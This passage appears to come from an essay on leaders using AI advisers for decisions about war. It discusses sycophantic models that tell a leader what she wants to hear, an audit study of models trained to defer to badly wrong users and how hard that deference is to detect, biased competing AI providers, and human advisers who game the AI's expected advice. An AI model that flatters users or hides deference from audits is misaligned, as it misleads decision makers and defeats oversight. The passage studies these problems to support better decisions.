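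An undecided leader should keep her view to herself, because the same model without flattery would give her the right answer 80% of the time. This may be difficult, since asking how to carry out a strike already suggests that she wants one, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may know her opinions. Her staff can ask the question once as a supporter of the war and once as an opponent. If the model agrees with both, they have learned little. If it gives both the same advice, they have learned which side its assessment of the evidence favors, though the two answers still count as a single assessment.

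The audits suggest that a tendency to defer can be hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of their models to agree with users even when the users were badly wrong. The investigator identified this in 17 of 64 runs when it relied on ordinary conversation, and in 41 when it could read summaries of longer exchanges that another program had conducted with the model. This suggests that testing a model with single questions may miss deference, though it doesn't show how common deference is in the models people actually use. If a leader argues with a model until its "no" becomes a "yes", the first answer may be the better evidence.

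A developer could also overcorrect. Suppose it trains the flattering model to object in a third of the cases where it would have agreed. The model now disagrees with the pro-war leader in 60% of unwise cases and 40% of wise ones, so the ratio between the two rates falls from 4 to 1.5. The same thing happened to the human adviser who opposed wars to seem fair-minded, except that here the developer's reputation is at stake.

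### Competing AI advisers

A leader who can't find an unbiased model might consult several whose biases differ. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study when this can serve a user as well as a model that shares her aims. They require that some weighted combination of the providers' aims comes close to the user's. For example, several medical models might each be designed to help patients recover but also to favour one company's drugs. If every company has a model, these biases cancel out on average.

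In one version of their theory, each provider commits to a way of answering, and the user picks the provider that serves her best. Suppose the user is a leader choosing between two providers, one hawkish and one dovish, whose aims average out to hers. Both offer poor advice, and better advice would be worth 10 to her. Because it would also lead to more wars, it would be worth 15 more than that to the hawkish provider and 15 less to the dovish one. The hawkish provider would therefore gain 25 and the dovish one would lose 5. Since the providers' aims average out to the leader's, their gains must add up to 20, so at least one of them always benefits from offering the better advice and being chosen.

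The argument fails if both providers lean the same way. If better advice would prevent some unwise wars, and two hawkish providers each value those wars at 15, each would lose 5 by offering that advice. Adding a third hawkish provider would not help. A leader needs the available models to include some that are more hawkish than she is and some that are more dovish. If developers have all trained their models to be cautious about war, even a large number of models may not include both.

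Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of biased models could match a user's judgements. They gave one model 100 different wordings of the same instructions and asked it to rate 1,000 ethical scenarios and a set of films. The best weighted combination had about half the squared error of the best single wording on the ethical scenarios, and about a quarter of it on the films. A plain average did poorly, and on the films it was worse than the best single wording. So a leader can't rely on a simple vote among models given different instructions. The researchers could find good weights because they had target answers to fit them to, and nobody has such answers for decisions about war.

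Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets of up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theory guaranteed, and in most cases she did significantly better with two providers than with one. But they describe their analysis as highly stylized. It assumes the user knows how each model will behave and draws correct conclusions from its advice. A leader who mistakes a dove for a hawk satisfies neither assumption. They add that models of cheap talk may better describe future AI agents if those agents adapt to users over time instead of following a fixed policy.

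Competition also works less reliably when many users share the same models. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, find that providers who tailor their models to each user can serve all of them well. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, the same condition no longer rules out uninformative advice. A government might therefore do better with a model tailored to it than with one sold to the general public. But a model tailored to a leader could also learn what she likes to hear.

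### Human advisers who anticipate the AI

Once a leader has an AI adviser, her human advisers may change what they tell her. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who can predict what an AI assistant will recommend but doesn't know whether the decision maker will ask it. The decision maker averages whatever advice she receives with her own initial estimate, giving more weight to sources she trusts more. The adviser wants her final decision as close as possible to his target, so he exaggerates in the opposite direction from the AI.

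For illustration, suppose an adviser thinks an operation needs 100,000 troops, which is also the leader's initial estimate. He expects the AI to recommend 60,000. She gives equal weight to her own estimate and to each source she consults. Liu and Sinchaisri's formula then gives these results:

| Chance that she asks the AI | What the adviser recommends | Her decision if she doesn't ask | Her decision if she asks |
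|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 100,000 | – |
| 50% | 112,300 | 106,200 | 90,800 |
| 100% | 140,000 | – | 100,000 |

He exaggerates more as she becomes more likely to consult the AI. He exaggerates most when she trusts it moderately, because he has no need to offset it if she trusts it very little and can't offset it if she trusts it almost completely.

The adviser in this example may be right about the number of troops needed. He would still look like a hawk to anyone who compared his recommendation with the true requirement, because he is compensating for an AI that recommends too few. A leader who judged his leaning from such recommendations would mistake him for a hawk, and might then give too much weight to his advice against a war.

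An AI's leaning can also make a human adviser appear to go against his own leaning. Suppose a general known for requesting large forces thinks a leader needs 100,000 troops, but expects the AI to recommend 140,000. If there is an even chance that she will ask the AI, he should recommend about 87,700. She may be surprised that a general with his record wants so few. A hawk's call for restraint therefore deserves less weight if he expected the AI to recommend more force. It deserves more weight if he expected the AI to advise restraint too, because he then had a reason to overstate the case for force.

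These results show what a calculating adviser would do, but officials may not behave this way. Liu and Sinchaisri ran an online experiment in which 69 people forecast a city's affairs, but the researchers decided how to adjust the advice, so the experiment does not show how human advisers would adjust it. A simple rule that offset the personal AI's expected error made participants' final forecasts more accurate on average, though it did not remove the error. The rule assumed that participants would ignore their own first estimates, but they gave those estimates about a third of the weight.

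The leader in the model also takes advice at face value. If she knew her adviser was offsetting the AI, she could correct for it, and he might exaggerate further in response, as the general did in the cheap-talk example. She could remove his reason to offset the AI by promising not to consult it, but only if he believed her. If she instead told him she would certainly consult it, he could choose a recommendation that led her exactly to his target, which would help her only if his target was right.
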